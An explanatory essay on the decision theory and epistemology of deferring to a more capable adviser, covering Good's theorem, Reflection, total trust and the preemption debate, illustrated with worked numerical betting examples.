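# When to defer to a more capable agent, and how deference can be exploited

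## What deference is and why an agent would choose it

An agent defers when it relies on another party's judgement although it could have relied on its own. A patient takes the dose that a doctor prescribes without checking the pharmacology, and a captain who does not know a harbour lets the local pilot steer. Philosophers study such cases in the theory of testimony and expertise. Economists model them as advice and delegation, usually between someone who must choose and someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Some researchers now ask when people should defer to AI systems, which may come to judge certain matters better than their users do. An agent can often get better results by relying on someone more capable, but doing so gives that party influence it can abuse.

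Call the agent that decides whether to rely on another the *deferrer*, and the party on whose judgement it may rely the *adviser*.

### Credence, expected utility and a small bet

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

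Suppose an act, such as a fishing trip that succeeds only in calm weather, gains 1 if conditions are good and loses 1 if they are bad, while doing nothing gains 0. If the deferrer's credence in good conditions is 0.6, acting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is better than doing nothing.

Suppose the deferrer also has an honest adviser that is right 90% of the time, whether conditions are good or bad, and acts only if the adviser says "good". It wins when conditions are good and the adviser says so, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It loses when conditions are bad but the adviser says "good", with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Following the adviser is therefore worth 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.6, so the adviser provides three quarters of the possible gain over acting without advice.

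### Updating, adopting and handing over

*Epistemic deference* means moving one's beliefs towards an adviser's because the adviser holds them, without having assessed the reasons. The entry *Epistemic deference* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also includes cases where one has heard the reasons and found them unpersuasive. Someone who works through the adviser's argument and accepts it has learned from the adviser but has not deferred. Formal epistemologists use the word even more broadly. *Deference Done Right* counts objective chances and one's own future credences among the "experts" to which an agent might defer, since the formal question is the same for all of them: what should my credence be, given the expert's?

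A deferrer can do three easily confused things with a capable adviser. It can *update on the advice*, combining it as evidence with what it already had. In the example, "good" then raises the deferrer's credence from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, about 0.93, and "bad" lowers it to 0.06/0.42, about 0.14. It can instead *adopt the adviser's opinion*. If the adviser started from even odds and knows its own reliability, its credence after looking into the matter is 0.9 or 0.1, and the deferrer takes that number as its own. Or it can *delegate*, letting the adviser choose. Delegating need not change the deferrer's beliefs, and the deferrer may never learn what the adviser thought.

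With 1 to win and 1 to lose, all of these lead to the same behaviour, because acting has positive expected value at any credence above 0.5. If the possible loss is 10, they lead to different behaviour, because the credence must now be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A deferrer that has updated to 0.93 acts, while one that has adopted the adviser's 0.9 does not. An adviser that has the same payoffs and makes the decision itself does not act either. If the deferrer's original 0.6 rested on information that the adviser lacked, adopting the adviser's credence discarded that information.

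Adopting an expert's credences and delegating decisions to it are nonetheless closely related. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises older results showing that, under standard conditions, an agent adopts an expert's credences on learning them if and only if it would willingly let the expert decide. The equivalence depends on the two wanting the same things. It also concerns willingness to delegate every decision, so a deferrer can willingly delegate the 1-against-1 bet and still have reason to keep the 1-against-10 bet.

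People also defer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. An employee may prefer another layout for a document but format it as the manager wants because both accept their roles. Soldiers obey orders for the same reason, as do committee members who carry out a decision they voted against. This lets a group act on one plan without everyone having to agree with it. In practice, the two kinds of deference are hard to separate, because managers often do know more, and subordinates can come to believe what they first accepted only as a working assumption.

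An agent may defer to get a better result or because it owes another party deference. A patient defers to a doctor for the sake of health, and no longer has that reason if a better doctor or a reliable home test becomes available. But a citizen may owe deference to a court whatever the results, as may a doctor to a competent patient who refuses treatment. Expected utility calculations apply directly only to deference as a means, and leave open whether anyone owes it for its own sake.

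### Good's theorem

The argument for listening to a capable adviser is a special case of a general result about evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. A horse named Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and much else about the race. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both probabilities are correct. The puzzle is why anyone would then rather bet using the probability based on more evidence.

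Good's answer was that a rational agent expects to do better that way. Let the agent choose among acts A<sub>j</sub>, with hypotheses H<sub>i</sub> about the world and a utility u<sub>ij</sub> for each act under each hypothesis. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible results E<sub>k</sub>. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result separately. If it does not look, it must pick one act for all of them. The theorem is that

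$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The left side is the value of deciding after the observation, and the right side is the value of deciding now. The left side adds up the maxima over the possible results, while the right side takes the maximum of the sums, so the left side is never smaller. The two are equal only when one act is best whatever the result.

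Advice fits this scheme because hearing an adviser speak is an observation. The deferrer learns for certain only that *the adviser says* conditions are good, which is evidence about the conditions to the extent that the adviser would say so more often in good conditions than in bad. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* works through an example in which a bettor gets a free racing tip, with the same payoffs as the fishing trip. The bettor only needs some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, and need not think the tipster reliable.

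| | Conditions good | Conditions bad | Contribution if the deferrer acts | Contribution if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser says "good" | 0.54 | 0.04 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Adviser says "bad" | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.30 | 0 |

A deferrer that decides before listening must make the same choice in both rows. If it acts, it gets 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, the value of acting alone. If it listens first, it can act in the top row and hold back in the bottom row, which gives 0.50.

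The gain shrinks as the adviser's accuracy falls, and it disappears at 60%, where hearing "bad" no longer pushes the deferrer's credence below one half and so never changes the decision. With a 55% adviser, the deferrer ignores the advice, acts, and still expects 0.2. Delegation, however, can leave the deferrer worse off than acting alone. Handing the choice to the 55% adviser is worth only 0.33 − 0.18 = 0.15, because a delegator can't ignore the advice. Good's theorem therefore supports listening to advice, but justifying delegation takes further premises.

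Deferring to a more accurate adviser improves outcomes only on average. An adviser that is right 90% of the time is still wrong one time in ten, and in those cases the deferrer may do worse than it would have on its own.

### When free evidence can hurt

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem is not a platitude, although it seems to amount to "look before you leap if looking is free". The proof is valid, so any exception must violate one of its assumptions, and several of those assumptions matter for advice.

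Making the observation must not change the decision problem itself. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. It would be foolish for the reader to find out who the murderer is before choosing, even if a plot summary is freely available, because knowing would spoil the novel. Asking for advice can also change the decision problem. If a buyer asks a neighbour whether a plot of land is worth having, the neighbour may buy it first.

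The agent must also be sure that it will revise its beliefs correctly and choose well afterwards. Revising correctly means *conditionalisation*, the rule that on learning E, an agent's new credence in a claim is its old credence in that claim given E. Skyrms gives far-fetched examples of failure, such as a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him update on the opposite of what he observes. A more ordinary example is a persuasive adviser. Suppose a deferrer knows that its adviser is no better than a coin toss, but also knows that it will do whatever the adviser recommends once the adviser starts talking. Listening is then worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the deferrer does better not to listen. This assumption is probably the one that matters most for the exploitation of deference, because the guarantee no longer holds when an adviser can get others to overrate it.

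A subtler requirement is that the possible results exclude one another, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of sixty directions, seen by someone whose glance is accurate only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so "even" looks more likely when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens at every even position. If a bet on either parity cost 60 cents and paid a dollar for a win, the person would decline both bets before looking and buy the losing one after. The example is disputable because it requires that people can fail to know what their own evidence is. A plain verdict of "good" or "bad" seems to avoid the problem, but vague or half-understood advice may not.

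The remaining assumptions concern the theory of rational choice. Good used Leonard Savage's framework, and his result can fail for agents who dislike variation between outcomes more than that framework allows. Skyrms shows that it also fails in *evidential* decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world, not only for what it causes. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that it does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents choose. The evidence need not be certain, however. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to observations that only make a claim more or less probable, so a deferrer that cannot hear the adviser clearly still has reason to listen.

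### The ordinary costs of deferring

Finding a good adviser and explaining the situation usually take time and often money. If the whole benefit of the advice is 0.3 and the downside of getting it is 0.4, consulting the adviser is a mistake. Wheeler reports a traditional Bayesian view that supposed exceptions to Good's principle hide some downside of learning, and that once it is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. The clock example shows that this defence does not cover every case, but it is a useful way to think about everyday deference.

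Other problems with deference appear only later. An opinion taken from someone else comes without the detail that produced it, and *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, argues that such an opinion therefore cannot guide action well or respond correctly to new evidence. Suppose the adviser said "bad" because of a storm to the west, and at noon the wind turns. The adviser would know at once whether that changes the verdict, but the deferrer has only the word "bad" and cannot tell unless it can still reach the adviser and ask again.

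Deference also slows the growth of skill, because people who follow someone else's judgement learn mainly about that judgement and less about where their own is wrong. The essay adds that people who habitually defer lose the motive to gather information, since they will defer anyway. This seems a real concern for someone who hopes to master a subject, but much less of one for someone who needs a single answer from a dentist. A beginner may learn faster by deferring for a while, provided they keep asking why the teacher is right.

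In a group the damage spreads, because three people who repeat one adviser's view can look like three independent witnesses.

### Where an adviser can fail

The 0.5 in the example depended on the adviser being honest and having good judgement and no agenda. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle traced bad advice to the lack of one or more of these: speakers form a false opinion because they lack good sense, or form a true one but do not say it, or are sensible and upright but lack goodwill towards their listeners, and so may not recommend the best course they know. He thought these were the only possible cases, and each calls for a different kind of trust.

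Trusting an adviser's *honesty* means trusting that it reports what it thinks. Suppose the adviser that is right 90% of the time always reports the opposite of its judgement. A deferrer that believes the reports acts only when the adviser thinks the action is bad, which is the wrong row of the table, and loses 0.3 on average. A deferrer that knows the reports are reversed can act when the adviser says "bad" and gain the full 0.5 on average. The adviser knows the same amount in both cases, so the harm comes from the deferrer's mistaken belief that the adviser is honest. The hard cases are those where the deferrer doesn't know which sort of adviser it has.

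Trusting an adviser's *aims* means trusting that it wants roughly what the deferrer wants. An adviser that earns a commission whenever the deferrer acts may have excellent judgement, but if it makes the decision, it will act every time, and the deferrer will get only 0.2, the same as it would alone. Deference can still be worthwhile when aims differ. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people sensibly hand their investments to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. An adviser that charged 0.1 and otherwise decided in the deferrer's interest would leave it with 0.4, twice what it could get alone.

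Trust in an adviser's *accuracy* is trust that its judgement tracks the facts better than one's own. The example fixed this accuracy at 90% for one question, but real advisers are better on some questions than others, and their stated degrees of confidence may be too high or too low. How accurate an adviser must be depends on how the deferrer will use its judgement. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) develops the exact requirement for letting an adviser with the same aims settle any decision, and calls it total trust. This requirement is weaker than a readiness to copy the adviser's every credence.

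## Trusting another's probabilities enough to decide by them

Suppose an adviser is honest and wants exactly what the deferrer wants. The deferrer then only has to worry about the adviser's accuracy, and needs a rule for how its own credences should depend on the adviser's. The simplest rule is to adopt the adviser's credences, but this fails when advisers have doubts about themselves. The theories below are attempts to find a better rule.

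### Reflection and modest experts

Write π for the deferrer's credences and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. If ρ is some particular set of credences, "P = ρ" is the claim that the expert's credences are exactly those. *Reflection* is the rule

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho,$$

where the dot stands for any claim at all. On learning that the expert has the credences ρ, the deferrer adopts every one of them. If a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, a deferrer that reflects the forecaster moves to 0.7 on hearing so.

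The trouble comes from *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. An expert can know its own opinions and still be modest, because "the expert" is a description, like "the best-informed doctor in the hospital", and the doctor who fits it may not be sure that she does. Dorst and colleagues also count a person's evidence as an expert. Evidence can be modest too, since it may support a claim while leaving some chance that it does not support that claim.

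Reflection cannot hold if the deferrer thinks that the expert might be modest. The proof is short:

1. Let ρ be the credences of a modest candidate who, for all the deferrer knows, is the expert. Because this candidate is modest, it is less than certain that the expert's credences are ρ. In symbols, ρ(P = ρ) < 1.
2. Any possible claim has probability 1 given itself, so π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = 1.
3. Reflection requires these two numbers to be equal, and they are not.

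A case adapted slightly from Dorst's *Evidence* makes the failure easier to see. Paul and Imani have the same evidence, each knows what the other thinks, and whichever of them has read the evidence correctly is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while Paul is 50-50. Suppose Paul learns that the expert has credence 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, he should stay at 0.5. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be Paul, and his credence that Imani is the expert should drop to 0.

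Refusing to defer to modest experts would rule out many good advisers, if Dorst is right about disagreement. He considers two people who look at the same pair of spoons and disagree about which is longer. Someone who was certain of having read the evidence correctly would have to treat the other's opinion as a mistake and learn nothing from it. Dorst thinks a sensible person becomes less confident instead, which makes sense only if they were already unsure of their reading. Not everyone accepts this, but it would be strange if an expert lost all claim to deference by admitting that someone else might know better.

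### New Reflection and the anti-expert

When the deferrer learns that certain credences are the expert ones, it learns something that a modest expert did not know. A natural repair is to imagine giving the expert this information too, and only then to copy it. The repaired rule is *New Reflection*:

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho).$$

This handles Paul's case. If Paul learned that he was the expert, he would drop his credence in Imani to 0, so 0 is now the credence to adopt. If an expert is already certain of being the expert, the extra information changes nothing, and Reflection and New Reflection are equivalent.

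Dorst and colleagues agree that New Reflection is necessary for deference but deny that it is sufficient. In their counterexample, there are two possible worlds, *a* and *b*, and the deferrer considers them equally likely. Whichever world is actual, the expert's credence in it is 0.2, so the expert thinks the other world is probably the actual one.

New Reflection nevertheless holds. The expert has a credence of 0.2 in *a* only in *a*, so a deferrer that learns the expert has this credence becomes certain of *a*. The expert would too if it learned the same thing, so the two agree. The same reasoning applies in *b*. But suppose a bet on which world is actual pays 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The expert bets on *b* in *a* and on *a* in *b*, so it loses 1 every time. A deferrer that picked a side by itself would have an expected payoff of 0.

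New Reflection fails here because it concerns only the opinions that the expert *would* have with more information, and leaves open whether the expert's actual opinions are any good. Dorst compares the two things a guide should provide to a map and a compass, and the anti-expert is like a good map with no compass. A map is useful once hikers know where they are and which way they face, but a hiker who has got turned around can follow it in exactly the wrong direction.

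Some philosophers have proposed instead that the deferrer's credence should equal its best estimate of the expert's credence. The anti-expert passes this test as well. The deferrer's estimate of the expert's credence in *a* is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches its own credence in *a*.

### Letting the expert's opinions decide

The anti-expert's faults become obvious when there is a decision to make, and Dorst and colleagues build their theory on this. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for *any* decision, that it be made using the expert's credences instead of one's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, which are combined with the deferrer's own utilities.

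Stated exactly, let S be the strategy of taking, in each possible world, the option with the highest expected utility by the expert's credences in that world. Let 𝔼<sub>π</sub> be the deferrer's expectation. The deferrer *values* the expert if, for every set of options and every option O in it,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(S) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi(O).$$

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the deferrer is again 50-50 between *a* and *b*, and the bet is the same, 1 against 1. This time the expert leans towards the truth.

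| Actual world | Expert's credence in *a* and *b* | Expert's expectation from betting on *a* | Expert's expectation from betting on *b* | Result of the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | bets on *a*, wins 1 |
| *b* | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | bets on *b*, wins 1 |

The deferrer's expected gain is 0 from betting alone and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 from letting the expert choose. The expert's record is perfect because the model is tiny and the expert has a different opinion in each world. But the expert would also do well on other bets, because in both worlds its credences are closer to the truth than a credence of 0.5.

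This expert is modest because in *a* it assigns probability 0.2 to *b*, where its opinion would be different. The deferrer values the expert but does not reflect it, since a deferrer who learned that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.8 would become certain of *a* rather than adopt 0.8.

That difference matters when the stakes are lopsided. Suppose the only bet available wins 1 if *a* is actual and loses 10 if *b* is. When *a* is actual, the expert's credence in *a* is 0.8, so it expects 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and declines. It also declines when *b* is actual. Leaving the decision to the expert is then worth 0, the same as the deferrer choosing alone, since the deferrer would also decline. If the deferrer could hear the expert's credence before choosing, it would take the bet whenever *a* was actual and expect 0.5. Valuing an expert means preferring its opinions to the opinions one has *before* hearing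 it. By Good's theorem, listening first and then choosing for oneself is normally at least as good as letting the expert decide.

### Total trust

Nobody can go through every possible decision to check whether they value an expert, so Dorst and colleagues looked for a condition on opinions that comes to the same thing. Let X be any quantity that depends on how the world is, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and let 𝔼(X) be the expert's estimate of it, whatever that is. The deferrer *totally trusts* the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

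$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

A deferrer who learns that the expert expects at least 10 millimetres of rain must also expect at least 10 millimetres. Applying the formula to −X gives the matching rule for "at most".

According to Dorst, "at least t" succeeds where Reflection's "exactly t" failed because learning an expert's exact credence can count against a claim. When Paul learned that the expert's credence in Imani was exactly 0.5, the alternative had been that it was 1, so the news made Imani less likely. Learning only that an expert's credence is above some level can't count against a claim, as long as the expert's credences tend to be higher when the claim is true. In Paul's case all the threshold conditions hold. Learning "at least 0.5" gives him no information, so he stays at 0.5. Learning "at least 0.7" points to Imani and moves him to 1, while "at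 most 0.5" points to himself and moves him to 0.

The central theorem is that a deferrer values an expert if and only if it totally trusts that expert. The reason is fairly easy to see when there are only two options. Let X be how much better a boat trip would be than staying at home. The expert picks the boat when it expects X to be at least 0. A deferrer that totally trusts the expert also expects X to be at least 0, given that the expert picked the boat. Likewise, given that the expert picked home, the deferrer expects home to be at least as good as the boat. So the deferrer cannot expect to do better by choosing an option in advance than by letting the expert choose. The proof is harder with more than two options.

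For the converse, suppose total trust fails. For example, the deferrer might expect X to be only 8 when the expert's estimate of it is at least 10. If the choice is between X and a fixed payment close enough below 10, the expert takes X only when its estimate is at least 10, and in those cases the deferrer would prefer the payment. One failure of trust about one quantity is therefore enough to produce a decision that the deferrer should make itself.

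The quantities in the formula can't be replaced by yes-or-no claims. Dorst had conjectured that trusting the expert's credences in claims, including its credences in one claim given another, would be enough. He and his colleagues later found a counterexample by computer. The deferrer meets this condition and gives three worlds credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those worlds, respectively. The expert's expected payoff is 6.9 in the first world, 0.3 in the second and 0.6 in the third, so it is sure to accept. The deferrer's expected payoff is −0.26, and hearing that the expert would accept doesn't change this, because the deferrer already knew it.

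A deferrer that plans to adopt an expert's opinions without valuing them can also suffer a guaranteed loss. Suppose it prefers some option to letting the expert choose. It will then pay a small fee to swap the results of the expert's choices for the results of that option. Once it has adopted the expert's opinions, it will swap back for free, so it loses the fee.

Total trust limits what credence a deferrer can have even when it is unsure what the expert thinks. If the deferrer is 90% sure that the expert's credence in a claim is at least 0.9, its own credence must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If its credence is only 0.6, it doesn't totally trust the expert. Dorst proves this bound for people deferring to their own evidence, but the arithmetic is the same for any expert.

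### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

So far the reason to defer has been practical, but someone might care only about having true beliefs. Dorst and colleagues show that this aim leads to the same condition, provided accuracy is measured broadly enough.

The *Brier score*, a familiar measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and a credence of 0.9 in a true claim scores 0.01. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone with a given credence expects that credence to score better than any other particular number, so they have no incentive to exaggerate. Many other measures are strictly proper, and they differ in which errors count for most. The deferrer totally trusts the expert about a quantity if and only if it expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as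 its own on *every* strictly proper measure.

Choosing which credences to hold, with accuracy as the payoff, is itself a decision, and an expert making it would choose the credences it already has. So an agent that would let the expert make all its decisions must expect the expert's credences to be at least as accurate as its own.

The opposite direction depends on the word "every", as another example from Dorst and colleagues shows. The deferrer gives three worlds credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expert's credence in the first world is 0.9 if either of the first two is actual, and 0.4 if the third is. The deferrer calculates that the expert's expected Brier score about the first world is 0.165, against 0.24 for its own, and that the expert does at least as well on every other claim. But if the deferrer learned that the expert's credence was 0.9, its own would be only 0.8. Suppose a ticket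 costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the first world is actual. The expert would buy it whenever its credence was 0.9, at an expected loss of 0.05 by the deferrer's calculation, while the deferrer alone would never buy it.

An adviser can therefore have a better average score than the deferrer on every question and still be the wrong one to make the decision at certain prices. The deferrer would rank ahead on a measure that gave most weight to errors around 0.85.

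Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof that makes the link between accuracy and decisions easier to see. It uses Jason Konek's measure, which scores all of a person's opinions at once by the gambles they would accept. A person's inaccuracy is the total they lose on gambles they wrongly accept plus the total they miss on gambles they wrongly refuse, with each gamble given some weight. Two people therefore differ in accuracy only because of the gambles on which they would choose differently. Under total trust, the deferrer expects the expert to do at least as well on those gambles as the deferrer would, whatever the weighting.

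Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only right measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an expert to be more accurate would not justify letting it decide, as cases like the ticket show. Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to allow many measures. Their argument will not persuade someone who never expected accuracy and good decisions to match so closely, but most people who defer probably do.

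### Trust about some questions only

Very few advisers should be trusted about everything. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the theory of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a national weather service, whose forecasts would deserve attention about rain but not about share prices. *Local* trust applies the threshold conditions, both "at least" and "at most", only to quantities that depend on a chosen question, so a deferrer can totally trust a forecaster about rain without trusting it at all about share prices.

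If an adviser knows its own credences and the deferrer wants to rely on exactly those, modesty does not arise, and total trust about everything is equivalent to Reflection. Total trust about a single question is still weaker than Reflection. The post illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice, who has only four levels of confidence.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
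|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, the deferrer's credence in rain is 40%. If it learns that Alice's credence is *at least* 75%, its own becomes 75%, because the rare days when she is certain of rain offset the days when she is overconfident. Its credence also meets each of the other thresholds when it learns that Alice's does, so the deferrer totally trusts Alice about rain. But if it learns that her credence is *exactly* 75%, its own should be 70%.

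To see what the 5 points are worth, consider a ticket that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Without Alice's forecast, the deferrer would decline the ticket and make nothing. If Alice chose for the deferrer, she would buy on the 40% of days when her credence is 75% or more. It rains on three quarters of those days, so she would make an average of 3 cents on each, or 1.2 cents per day overall. A deferrer that heard her forecast and then chose for itself would buy only when she was certain. It would make 28 cents on one day in fifteen, or about 1.9 cents per day. Letting Alice choose is better than the deferrer choosing unaided at this price, and at least as good at every other price. The deferrer can still improve on her choices because it knows something about Alice that her forecast leaves out.

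The deferrer trusts Alice about rain, but this trust does not extend to bets that also depend on her forecasts. Suppose the 72-cent ticket is void unless her credence is exactly 75%. She would still buy it, and the deferrer would expect to lose 2 cents, so it should not leave this choice to her. A reader of the post objected that the example seemed to have nothing to do with trust being local, since rain is the only topic, but the ticket's payoff depends on what Alice thinks as well as on the weather.

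A little overconfidence would be enough to make deferring to Alice a mistake at some prices. If it rained on only 65% of the days when she said 75%, it would rain on about 71% of the days when she said 75% or more, and the deferrer should stop letting her buy tickets at 74 cents. An adviser can be much more underconfident than that without doing harm. Herrmann and colleagues describe one whose credence in rain is always 0.6 or 0.4, although it always rains when the credence is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4. A deferrer whose own credence is 0.5 should let this adviser decide on any simple rain ticket, whatever the price. Still, on hearing "0.6", the deferrer would want to buy at 90 cents, and the adviser would refuse.

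A patient is often in a similar position when a doctor says a treatment has a 70% chance of working. The doctor's estimate may be a better basis for the decision than the patient's earlier beliefs, but the patient may still know something about their own medical history that should change it. In the local theory, Dorst and colleagues proved that a deferrer that would leave an expert every decision on a question must totally trust the expert on that question. They conjectured the converse, that a deferrer that totally trusts an expert on a question would leave the expert every decision on it, but this remains unproven.

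### Whether real advisers can earn it

Herrmann and colleagues, who study when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, object that total trust is rarely satisfied in practice. Theoretical work by Dorst and colleagues gives reasons to believe them. They showed that for anyone to trust an expert totally, each set of probabilities the expert might have must be a weighted average of that same set, updated on the fact that it is the expert's, and the other sets that it gives some chance of being the expert's. The deferrer's own probabilities must also be a weighted average of the sets the expert might have.

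Small departures are enough to break the first of these conditions. Suppose there are three worlds. In the first and third, the expert gives a credence of 1/2 to the truth and 1/4 to each alternative. In the second, its credences are 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16. A deferrer that finds all three worlds equally likely can totally trust this expert. But if the expert's credences in the second world were 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, no one could. Consider a bet that pays 5, −1 or −10 in the three worlds. The expert would now accept it only in the second world, where it expects to gain 1/8 but actually loses 1. The expert is still competent by ordinary standards, since it gives the true world the highest credence in every case.

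Even the adviser from the fishing trip fails, although it is honest, shares the deferrer's aims and is right 90% of the time. When it says "bad", its credence that conditions are good is 0.1, but the deferrer's should be about 0.14, so the "at most" condition does not hold. Suppose a ticket costs 0.12 and pays 1 if conditions are good. The deferrer alone would always buy it and expect to gain 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. The adviser would buy it only when it thought conditions were good, so letting the adviser decide is worth 0.54 − 0.58 × 0.12, or about 0.47.

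The objection is correct, but the example shows that it can matter little. Delegating is worse than deciding alone only if the price lies between 0.10 and about 0.14, and then only slightly. If every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, delegating is worth 0.255 on average, against 0.18 for deciding alone. The deferrer could also remove the problem by telling the adviser why it started at 0.6. If the reason is sound and the adviser takes it into account, the adviser's credences become 0.93 and 0.14, and the deferrer can adopt them outright.

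Herrmann and colleagues similarly conclude that deferring on a limited range of decisions does not require total trust. It is enough that the adviser does better on average over the problems likely to come up. This seems the right way to treat the theory of Dorst and colleagues, which was meant to describe complete deference to experts such as objective chances and one's own evidence. These have a better claim to complete deference than any person does. A human adviser who fails the test may still deserve to make most of the decisions in their field, and how they fail often shows which decisions to keep for oneself.

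An average, however, is only as reliable as the deferrer's guess about which problems will come up. A deferrer that expects all prices to be equally likely should delegate, but not if the ticket seller has noticed which ones the adviser gets wrong.

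## Whether an expert's opinion should replace one's own reasons

When the fishing adviser said "good", the deferrer could combine the advice with its own information and reach 0.93, or set that information aside and adopt the adviser's 0.9. Philosophers of expertise disagree about which a layperson should do. On the *preemption* view, a recognised expert's opinion replaces the layperson's own reasons. On the *total evidence* view, the opinion is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest. The two views differ by only 0.03 in the fishing example, but they can differ greatly when an expert says something that the layperson has strong reasons to think false.

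### From political authority to belief

The preemption view began as a theory about obedience. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that a legitimate authority's decisions replace some of the reasons on which people would otherwise act. Suppose two business partners take a quarrel to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on both sides and gives a ruling. If the partners then weigh the same reasons again, counting the ruling as one more, they will probably start quarrelling again, and the arbitrator will have been no use. Raz thought people should accept an authority when they would act on the right reasons more reliably by following it than by judging for themselves.

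Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). With a doctor as the authority, her main claims are:

1. *Content independence.* The patient's reason to believe the doctor does not depend on what the doctor believes. If the doctor had diagnosed a fracture instead of a sprain, the patient would have had reason to believe in the fracture.
2. *Dependency.* The doctor forms beliefs in a way that the patient, thinking conscientiously, considers worth imitating.
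3. *Justification.* The patient conscientiously judges that believing the doctor is more likely to lead to the truth than working out the answer alone.
4. *Preemption.* The doctor's belief is a reason that replaces the patient's other reasons on the matter, and the patient does not simply add it to them.

Someone can accept everything else on this list and still reject preemption. A patient who thought her ankle was broken and now defers to an expert can still remember her reasons, but she no longer bases any belief about the ankle on them.

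Even some philosophers who accept the conclusion doubt the analogy with politics. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts preemption but argues that Zagzebski's justification of it overlooks differences between practical and epistemic authority. Sarah Wright also denies that Raz's arguments carry over, in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016). Jäger's overview of the debate, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), mentions Benjamin McMyler's point that people can obey an authority without trusting it to command the right thing, but cannot believe an expert without trusting the expert to be right. The arbitrator's ruling may be worth following even if it is mistaken, because it ends the quarrel, while a mistaken diagnosis has no comparable use.

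### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption does not depend on the analogy. Raz made it for authority in general, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. Suppose that an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both would be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. Only the expert would be right on 27, and only the layperson on 7.

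A layperson who always adopts the expert's answer gets 90 right. If the layperson instead gives the expert's answers extra weight, but still sides with their own answer in half of the 34 disagreements without regard to who is right, they get 63 + 17 = 80 right. That is better than the 70 they would get alone but worse than 90. A layperson who keeps their own answer in any share of the disagreements, chosen this way, will do worse than the expert.

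The argument assumes that a layperson who always defers is exactly as accurate as the expert, and that a layperson who does anything else is less accurate. The first premise seems beyond dispute, but critics have attacked the second. Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. If the layperson in the example is certain in 6 of the 34 disagreements and right in 4 of those, this policy scores 90 + 4 − 2 = 92.

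Preemptionists can reply that Lackey's policy works only for someone who can recognise the expert's mistakes. Anyone who can do that is a better judge of those questions than the expert, so the expert was never an authority on them. This reply saves the argument but makes it nearly true by definition, and it's little help to a layperson who doesn't know in advance which questions they can judge better than the expert.

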